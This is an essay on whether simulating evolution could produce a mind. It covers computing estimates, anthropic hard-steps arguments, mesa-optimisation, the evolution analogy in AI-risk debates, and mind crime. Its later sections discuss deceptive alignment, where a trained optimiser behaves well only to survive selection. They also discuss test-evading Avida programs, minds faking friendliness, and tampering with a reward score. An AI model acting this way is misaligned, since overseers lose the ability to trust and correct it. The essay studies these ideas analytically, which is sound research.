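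A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the low-end total to 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a laptop running at 10^12 FLOPS could do overnight. Researchers have run far larger evolutionary searches without producing anything like a mind, so either the saving is smaller or nobody yet knows how to achieve it. If the high-end total is right, however, the same saving would only reduce it to about the amount of computing used to train Grok 4.

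### The cost of bodies and a world

Both neuron counts leave out everything outside the brain. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, finds Cotra's estimate of brain computation plausible enough but argues that simulating evolution would also require simulating the animals' bodies and environment.

At first sight, simulating a world seems to take little computing. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate the amount for two of Sempere's examples. The hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a supercomputer used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10^13. Running them for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, at most about four trillionths of Cotra's 10^41.

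But that figure covers one Minecraft world shared by 10^21 animals. Running a Minecraft world takes 50 million times as much computing as running a nematode's nervous system, so giving every animal its own world would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The actual amount depends on how much of the surroundings the program has to calculate separately for each animal. Even a millionth of a Minecraft world per animal would take 50 times as much computing as the animals' nervous systems.

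Other estimates start from the whole planet. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose counted atoms, reasoning that natural selection acts on DNA, so a safe upper bound should include molecules. The estimate allows one operation per atom per second for 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over evolutionary history, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. The factor of a million is a guess, and Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom is far too few.

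Ege Erdil instead treated the Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. He divided the Earth's energy supply by Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then reduced the result by a large factor, because real systems are much less efficient and most of the energy never goes into anything relevant. His estimate was 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body or brain, which lowered the total to 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

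They offer these totals as upper bounds, but the totals can only limit how much computing happened on Earth. Simulating a physical process may take far more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. A stone falls without anything computing its path, but a simulation of the fall has to compute it. A simulation of evolution would likewise have to compute whatever part of the physics the animals need.

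### Does the world have to resemble nature?

Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving would probably evolve intelligence more efficiently than one that copies nature as closely as possible, and so also rewards fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. Simulating an environment accurately down to its particles would take an infeasible amount of computing. Putting the creatures into robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but robots can't run faster than real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

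Bostrom had made a similar suggestion in an old mailing-list message, *Re: Genius Dogs*. He proposed a strategic game with many players, set in a world where they could build things, and saw no reason to simulate a realistic biosphere. The game would keep getting harder as the opponents evolved, without anyone writing new tests, unless it settled into one of the stalemates or cycles that Lehman and Stanley noted.

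The robot experiments support the idea that a simulation can leave out a great deal, but Jakobi could simplify his maze so much because he knew what the task depended on. Nobody knows what general intelligence depends on. It may require tools, weather, language, rivals or long childhoods, and a simulation that left out something essential could produce creatures that do very well in their own world but can't do anything else.

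A designed environment also needs a scoring rule, and writing a good one may be harder than simulating the world. In Avida, no population evolved the hardest logic function unless simpler functions were also rewarded. To evolve intelligence, designers would have to find a similar series of steps and make sure that creatures couldn't pass the tests by exploiting flaws in them. Natural selection managed without a designer partly because the real world has so many problems to solve and so few flaws of this kind.

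Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence and made little progress. One of their ideas was to include only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microbes, which affected human evolution without anyone seeing them. They also recognised that simplifying the world undermines the purpose of the estimate, which is appealing because it describes a process known to have worked. Bostrom had made the same point on the mailing list, saying that the estimate is no longer a certain upper bound once the simulation is idealised.

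The simulated neurons can probably be simpler than real ones. Copying an existing brain might require every detail that the brain happens to use, just as Bird and Layzell's simulation of their evolved oscillators failed because some of the physics was missing. But a population that evolves in a simulator adapts to the parts it has there, which is why Koza's circuits worked in theirs. This is a reason to give more weight to the rows of the table that need less computing, although evolution might need larger brains or more generations to make up for very crude neurons.

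### Whether the anchor is useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, so the amount evolution needed doesn't help predict how much engineers will need.

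Yudkowsky recalls someone calculating around 2006 that evolution had used about 10^43 operations, and concluding that AI was a long way off. He thought even then that the figure was bound to overestimate the computing AI would need. People would resort to repeating evolution if they had no idea how to design a mind, but since knowledge accumulates, they were likely to find a method that needed less computing. He therefore thought it was a mistake to treat the figure as equally likely to be too high or too low.

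Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast, and she did not claim that AI would need as much computing as evolution. In a passage quoted by Ahuja and Schmidt, she makes the weaker claim that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using the algorithms of 2020 and an amount of computing somewhere between a human lifetime's and evolution's. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defends the report on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits.

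This answers the comparison with 20 watts, which is a reason not to use the anchor as a best guess but not a reason to reject it as a ceiling. Sempere's objection is more damaging to the ceiling. The computation done by brains during evolution produced a mind only because those brains had a planet to evolve on, and the 10^41 FLOP doesn't include simulating that planet. So the figure is probably far too high as an estimate of what AI requires, but it isn't a guaranteed maximum for evolving a mind.

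Alexander thinks Cotra's overall forecast was too slow. According to his earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. By 2026 he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data suggested that their efficiency was tripling each year. When another analyst put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. Alexander adds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but that Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates was holding up well.

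Training Grok 4 took less than two parts in 10^15 of the computing in the low-end estimate for evolution, and AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours. Engineers clearly did not need as much computing as evolution to get this far, which favours the argument from problem difficulty over the argument from evolutionary algorithms. But these systems learned from human writing, which a population of simulated worms would not have. The success of gradient training is therefore weak evidence that evolving a mind from nothing would take little computing, though it gives engineers less reason to try.

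## Does our own evolution show that minds are easy to find?

Every estimate of the computing it would take to evolve a mind starts from what happened on Earth. That makes sense only if a second search of the same size would probably succeed too. But perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Our existence can't rule this out, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence caused by the fact that only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

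Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two extremes. In one, most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one living planet in 10^1000 does. (The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.)

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. The sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would probably live on a planet without it. Our own intelligence provides no such evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where nothing intelligent had evolved.

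### Two rules for correcting the bias

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself in (all humans, say, or all intelligent beings). Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

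Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the arrangement, but nobody can see the other rooms. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

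Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, waking up tells you nothing about the coin, because everyone in your reference class wakes up in a room either way. The room number does. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{rooms 1 to 10})=\frac{\frac12\times 1}{\frac12\times 1+\frac12\times\frac{10}{1000}}=\frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your position. Before you learn the room number, that number is ten for heads and a thousand for tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. After you learn it, the number is ten in both cases, so the odds are even.

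| Assumption | Chance of heads on waking | Chance of heads after learning the room is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

Betting provides an argument for the Self-Indication Assumption. If God repeated the experiment many times and everyone bet on tails when they woke up, about 99% of the bets would win. Shulman also describes a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number after heads and a hundred after tails. If the show calls you, tails is clearly more likely. Whether the comparison works depends on whether existing is like getting a call. A critic can reply that it isn't, because you existed before the show called and might not have got a call, but nobody exists before they are created.

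The Self-Sampling Assumption has its own problem, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in it is in those rooms whichever way the coin landed, so the odds stay even. The choice of class makes no significant difference once you add the Self-Indication Assumption.

### Why the Self-Indication Assumption favours easy minds

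Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that intelligence evolves on most living planets and that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. There should be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us in the first case, so the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy intelligence about 10^1000 times as likely as hard intelligence. Ordinary evidence could hardly change that conclusion. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, easy intelligence would still be more likely by a factor of 10^976.

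Intelligence appeared on Earth only after about 4.5 billion years, and we see no sign of aliens. Both observations limit how easily intelligence can evolve. If minds arose quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on an old planet with no sign of aliens. Shulman and Bostrom note that the Self-Indication Assumption then favours explanations for the absence of visible aliens that still allow intelligence to be common, such as the impossibility of travel between stars.

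If computers can produce conscious observers, it also favours the idea that we are living in a simulation, because simulated people with experiences like ours could vastly outnumber unsimulated people. Intelligence would then need to evolve only often enough for some civilisation to claim most of the resources for computing. So Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rarely as on one planet in 10^1000.

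Many people think this is far too much to learn from the fact that we exist. In a well-known thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption tells them they don't need an experiment to choose between the theories, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Worse, under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it.

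Some people accept conclusions of this kind. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, argues that universes where life can spread between stars would have a billion times more civilisations than universes where it can't, so we probably live in one where it can. Anyone who finds this argument too hasty has to look at the details of evolution on Earth, as does anyone who uses the Self-Sampling Assumption.

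### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the existence of human intelligence isn't evidence of how hard it was to evolve, and neither is anything our ancestors needed to produce us. But nothing guaranteed that other animals would become clever too, so convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, can be evidence. Suppose an ability that observers don't need exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and the two figures seem equally likely at first. Finding the ability on Earth then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

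The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago, and some researchers rate elephants as comparable to the great apes at tool use, number sense and recognising themselves in a mirror.

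This is good evidence that evolving complex learning, memory and tool use from a simple nervous system doesn't take extraordinary luck. That covers a large part of what a simulation would have to evolve, but not the steps before or after it.

The gap at the beginning concerns the worm, the common ancestor from which all these animals inherited their neurons. Nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once. The worm may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages and look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. If producing the worm took extraordinary luck, all its descendants would have benefited, so we can't detect that luck by counting the clever ones.

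No animal outside our own lineage has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can play superbly but can't be developed into a general mind. But the first species to reach human-level intelligence may also stop others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct. We would then be the only species at that level even if the last steps to it were easy.

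### Why rare steps look evenly spaced

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. He saw no reason for evolution's average time to produce intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence rarely evolves before a planet becomes uninhabitable.

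He suggested that evolution had to get through one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. Among the planets where evolution gets through them all, the hardest steps don't take the longest.

In a hypothetical game of ten rounds, a player succeeds only if two events happen in order. The first has a 1% chance in each round. Once it has happened, the second has a 0.01% chance in each later round. Only about one game in 23,000 succeeds. There are 45 ways to succeed, such as rounds 2 and 7 or rounds 4 and 5, and each has a probability of roughly one in a million. Because these 45 ways are nearly equally likely, the two events in a successful game fall almost at random among the ten rounds. In those games, each event takes a little under four rounds on average, although one is 100 times less likely per round than the other. Making the harder event a trillion times less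 likely would make success far rarer but would hardly change when the events happen in successful games.

Carter proved this for steps of equal difficulty, and the economist Robin Hanson used simulations to check that it holds approximately when the difficulties vary. If n hard steps all finish within a habitable period T, the chance that they finish by an earlier time t is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

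and the time left over averages T/(n + 1). Suppose that the Earth will be habitable for 5.5 billion years in all and has 1.1 billion left. We have then used 80% of the time. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7 or about 21% of successful planets would have finished this early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is 2 in 10 billion. Four steps would leave exactly 1.1 billion years on average, and four is also the best guess of Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*. Carter had originally allowed only one or two because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning normally. He revisited the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

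So evolution probably didn't depend on hundreds of strokes of luck, which rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step could account for all the improbability in the one-in-10^1000 case.

The timing also suggests where the hard steps were. If there were seven and the last was the arrival of humans, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%, but the chance that any fell in the 560 million years since the worm is about 56%. So timing alone is weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve brains, and the case that it was easy depends mostly on the octopuses and crows.

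### Were the hard steps really hard?

Carter's argument assumes that nothing else delayed us. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) argues that something else did. It considers the five candidate steps that earlier authors proposed most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which is roughly what the hard-steps model predicts.

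But Mills and colleagues think that oxygen could explain much of the timing. The air contained almost none for the first half of the Earth's history, so neither complex cells nor animals could have evolved then. People can't live permanently with less than 53 to 59% of today's level, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. On this view, we evolved late because the planet wasn't suitable earlier. Oxygen can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, so for those they suggest other conditions, such as the cooling of the oceans.

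They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were so unlikely. Later attempts may have failed because the first success had already filled the niche or changed the environment. Other successes may have died out without a trace. Most photosynthetic organelles in plants and algae descend from a single ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium. Biologists long treated this merger as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic organelle in a separate merger about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a similar lineage had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about its merger.

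Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological. They propose looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If their account is right, oxygen should be common on the older ones.

The reassessment undermines Carter's reason for thinking intelligence rare, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. A step that requires oxygen can still be very unlikely once oxygen is available. A late start also tightens the limit on how many such steps there could have been. Suppose that n hard steps could not begin until 400 million years ago and that 1.1 billion years remain. The chance of finishing them by now is (0.4/1.5)^n, or 27% for one step, 7% for two and 2% for three.

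### How much luck a simulation would have to replace

A simulation that had to repeat Earth's luck as well as its evolution would need more computing than Earth's brains did. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion, estimates how much more, using Hanson's work on how far apart alien civilisations are likely to arise. It infers that, in roughly 10 billion years, a planet has about a 10^−20 chance of producing a civilisation that expands through space.

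One way to make up for such odds is to simulate 10^20 planets. A longer search on one planet can be far cheaper, because the chance of completing N hard steps grows as the Nth power of the time. With ten steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 1,024. To raise it from 10^−20 to roughly even odds, the search has to run 10^(20/N) times as long. Applied to the low-end estimate of 3 × 10^41 operations for Earth's brains, this gives:

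| Hard steps (N) | How many times longer | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 3 × 10^51 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 |

The discussion uses Hanson's figure of about ten steps and treats the resulting factor of 100 as relatively insignificant. That is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the difficulty is spread fairly evenly across the steps. If nearly all of it lies in one step, the search needs about 10^20 times as long however many other steps there are, and we can't tell from the timing which is the case. The starting odds are also uncertain, and if they were one in 10^1000, even ten equal steps would require 10^100 times as long.

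It matters more which steps needed the luck, since a simulation can skip some of them. Programmers don't have to evolve life, photosynthesis or complex cells. If those were the hard steps, the correction disappears, even if Earth is the only inhabited planet in the galaxy. Shulman lists three possibilities for what came after the worm, and each has different consequences for somebody trying to evolve a mind:

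- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a simple nervous system. A search on the scale of Earth's would then probably succeed, and the obstacle is the computing.
- The step from animals like crows and octopuses to humans was hard. A simulation might produce clever animals again and again and never get past them.
- The worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend. A population built from neurons that a programmer had invented might stop at insects, but the programmer could try to copy the design from living animals.

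Anyone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption can be confident that minds are not astronomically hard to evolve, though a search might still take some orders of magnitude more effort than evolution on Earth did. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, all three possibilities remain open. The evidence from animals and timing makes a hard step near the end less likely but doesn't exclude it. If Mills and colleagues are right, the composition of the air held evolution back for much of Earth's history, and a simulation could skip that delay. But the estimates already start with the first neurons, less than a billion years ago, so starting 400 million years ago instead would cut them by a factor of only about 2.5.

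Shulman also infers from the lack of room for hard steps near the end that there may be little warning between a machine with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee and one with ours. In a simulation that covered a billion years of evolution in one year, the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take about two days.

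## What an evolved mind would want, and the ethics of evolving one

The people running such a simulation would have only two days to find out what the new minds wanted. Our own species is evidence that the minds might not want what the fitness function had rewarded. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet hardly anyone cares how common their genes become. People pursue food, status and affection, and many use contraception to have sex without passing on any genes. The creatures in the simulation might also be able to suffer, so running it could be wrong even if it worked.

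### How a search can produce something with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody looked for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a chess program that looks ahead is an optimiser, but the evolved clocks and antennas are not.

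If a search for good designs finds a design that also searches, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the original search the base optimizer and the design it finds a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). They summarise the relationship as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr),\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\bigr)$$

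Here θ is the design and π_θ is the behaviour it chooses. O_base is the score that decides which design wins, and O_mesa is the design's own objective. The score depends only on behaviour, so two designs with different objectives do equally well if they behave alike during training. Suppose a program learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It would score the same whether it wanted to reach doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that wanted red things would head for the furniture.

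Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a search might produce an optimiser at all. Suppose the search can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities, and the world contains N situations that each need a different response. Giving the design an internal search worth x bits costs f(x), and the rest goes into tuning its responses in advance. Each situation then gets

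$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. Say that one bit of internal search costs ten. In a world with five situations, spending those ten bits on ready-made responses would give each situation two bits, so internal search isn't worth it. In a world with a thousand situations they would give each only a hundredth of a bit, and internal search is 100 times better value. Any environment varied enough to produce general intelligence would probably favour optimisers for this reason.

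An objective that copied the fitness function exactly would often be a bad design. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out why eating, making friends and avoiding injury help. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child would have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Early humans also could not perceive DNA, so to give them this goal, their genes would have had to encode a model of genetics. Hunger and pain need much less description because they depend directly on the body.

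These substitute goals fail when circumstances change. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it discovers that it can fill the vacuum cleaner with soil from a potted plant. Worse, an optimiser that understood how it was being selected might behave well only to survive selection, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. The programs in Avida that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's tests survived selection in a similar way, without understanding anything.

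### The analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Hubinger and colleagues offered human evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give it a bigger role in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to challenge the intuition that selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AIs.

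In a critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented fast food. Better technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one, and he expects something similar to happen with AIs that are helpful today.

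Yudkowsky argued earlier that abilities will survive such a change better than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which a learner can correct in any environment. A goal that differs from the intended one only in untested situations causes no errors during training, so nothing corrects it.

### Objections from Pope and Byrnes

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped genes, which build a learning system with certain rewards, and each person's values come from what that system learns during their life. Training adjusts a neural network's behaviour directly, so Pope thinks a person's learning is a better comparison for training than evolution is. There are also billions of people to study, but human evolution happened only once.

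This comparison is only partly reassuring. Pope acknowledges that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a relative, so the values they learned differ from the reward that trained them. But he sees a closer connection between values and that reward than between values and genes. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, probably doesn't want a future without any.

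Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. He argues that modern people learned their values in the modern world, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs in different environments than one system moved between them. Elsewhere he adds that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did, and selection could not favor those who valued it more.

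The "sharp left turn" in his title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many fields while the methods for controlling it stop working. Pope accepts that human abilities made a similar jump, but attributes it to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and before culture nearly everything it had learned was lost when its owner died. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000, knowledge grows about 100,000 times as fast as evolution can add to it. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar jump waiting to happen. He thinks recreating one would take an obviously dangerous design. A developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards don't refer to human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer search, and never intervene.

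The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021). Under the analogy, an automated search would design most of the AI's learning algorithm, and people would be puzzled by how it works. Byrnes expects people to write the algorithm themselves and use automated search only to adjust its settings. He compares the genome to the program's source code, a human lifetime to training, and evolution to the engineers' work. He doesn't claim that this would be safer.

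Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, disagrees with Pope about the jump. He argues that passing on knowledge is only part of how people make progress, because they also judge which ideas make sense and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. An AI that could do this in every field could go far beyond its training, and its inventions would give it options that nobody had tested it on.

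Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who gives humans their learning system and innate drives and then leaves for 100,000 years. The taste for sweetness she gives them makes sense in the world she knows, but she doesn't foresee Coca-Cola. A similar gap therefore arises without natural selection, from fixed rewards, a lot of unsupervised learning and new technology, all of which an AI could have. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic but finds some reasons for reassurance.

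Readers of Pope's essay have asked whether newer AI systems, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, bring back the two-level structure he thought was missing. One reader replied that training can change a model based on the contents of its reasoning, while natural selection had no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next.

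*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises another objection, that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. That is true, but the argument depends only on the fact that selection for one result produced minds that pursue other things.

Pope's objections seriously weaken the case for using human evolution to predict what language models will want. They don't apply to the example of the red doors, which depends on training that doesn't distinguish between two objectives, not on how animals evolved.

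### Which parts apply to a mind that really was evolved

The simulation whose computing needs Shulman and Bostrom estimated closely matches Pope's list of things no sensible developer would do. Each creature would learn throughout its life, the program would then delete it, and only its success at reproducing would affect the next generation. So the main objection to the analogy does not apply here. We should expect such creatures to have drives that worked in their simulated world, with no particular desire to score well or to help whoever ran the simulation.

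A jump caused by culture is also more plausible here. If the creatures began to teach one another, their knowledge could grow much faster than their brains evolved. At the speed Shulman and Bostrom assumed, simulating the 10,000 years since farming began would take about five minutes.

Evolved minds might also want unpleasant things. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and favours cooperation only under specific conditions, so evolved aliens might well share our selfishness and hunger for power. Optimists reply that AI is different because people design it, but that reply is weak if the AI evolves in a simulation that copies nature or in the competitive game Bostrom suggested.

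But engineers could do things that natural selection couldn't. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that selective breeding is a better comparison than natural evolution. He thinks that carefully breeding minds for friendliness might keep working until they were far more capable than humans are now. Dogs offer some support for this, since people have bred them to be friendly and most are. But a capable mind, unlike a dog, might work out what its breeders are looking for and fake it.

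Engineers might also give each creature a sense that reported its fitness score, something no animal has ever had. The creature could then learn to value the score directly. It might come to want a high score more than whatever the score was supposed to measure, and look for ways to tamper with the score.

These conclusions depend on whether the creatures learn during their lives, not just on whether selection produced them. The search directly changed the weights of the maze robots and of the language models that Qiu's group fine-tuned, so Pope's objection applies to them almost as well as it does to gradient training. It doesn't apply to a search for learning rules, such as AutoML-Zero, if those rules produce minds with their own goals.

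### Harm to simulated creatures

Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the mistreatment of morally important beings inside a computer. An AI could simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through terrible situations to see how they react, and then delete them. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, explains that this would be wrong even if the simulated people weren't copies of real ones. It also describes a superintelligence that imagines how life might evolve on a planet like Earth in such detail that the imagined inhabitants are conscious.

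Bostrom thought mind crime would be especially hard to avoid if people used evolution to produce human-like intelligence, at least if the process resembled natural evolution. He remarked that no ethics committee would have approved natural evolution as an experiment. Most animals die young, many of them from hunger, disease or predators, and selection works through these deaths.

This is so serious because of its possible scale. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects alive at any time, which over a billion years comes to 10^28 years of insect life. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that simulated insects can suffer, the expected amount of life capable of suffering is still 10^22 years, at least a billion times as much as all human lives so far put together. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call possible outcomes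 with severe suffering on such a scale "suffering risks". The total is so large that a moderate discount doesn't make it small, though one can doubt that a year of an insect's life matters as much as a year of a person's, or that anyone should multiply such tiny probabilities by such huge numbers.

Whether simulated animals would suffer depends on what consciousness is. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Their argument doesn't settle whether a simulated animal has experiences. On one common view, the mind consists of what the brain computes, so a good enough simulation of a brain in pain would be in pain. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reply that simulating a process doesn't reproduce its effects,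 just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. If they are right, the simulation harms no one, however many creatures it contains.

Even on the first view, the simulation has to reproduce whatever part of the computation matters. The simulation that needs the least computing power in Shulman and Bostrom's estimates treats groups of neurons together, which might leave out whatever makes pain feel bad. But selection would still favour creatures that avoided injury and learned from it, so something with the same function as pain would probably evolve. If having that function is enough to make it pain, then crude simulations are an ethical concern too.

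### Ways to reduce the harm

*The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on Bostrom's website, suggests adapting the "Three Rs" that govern medical research on animals: replacement (using methods that need no animals), reduction (using fewer animals) and refinement (causing less pain). It warns that the rules can't simply be copied, because digital minds may differ from animals in many ways.

For simulated evolution, replacement could mean designing the mind by other methods, or starting from a copy of an existing nervous system instead of evolving one. Engineers would want reduction anyway, because it saves computing. If short tests and better-chosen mutations cut the number of creature-years by a factor of ten billion, the expected total falls from 10^22 years to 10^12, which is roughly the total number of years humans have lived so far. Using simpler neurons also saves computing, but it doesn't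 reduce the number of creatures.

Refinement is harder to judge. A program can remove a badly designed creature without predators, by stopping the simulation as soon as it has a score. It might also be possible to evolve learners without pain. If a creature lives for a fixed time and learns by comparing rewards, adding 12 to every reward doesn't change its best behaviour, because choosing between −10 and −8 is the same problem as choosing between 2 and 4. The change does matter if the creature's actions can shorten its life, because a creature with only negative rewards does best by dying early. Nobody knows whether negative rewards feel bad to the creature or whether positive ones feel good.

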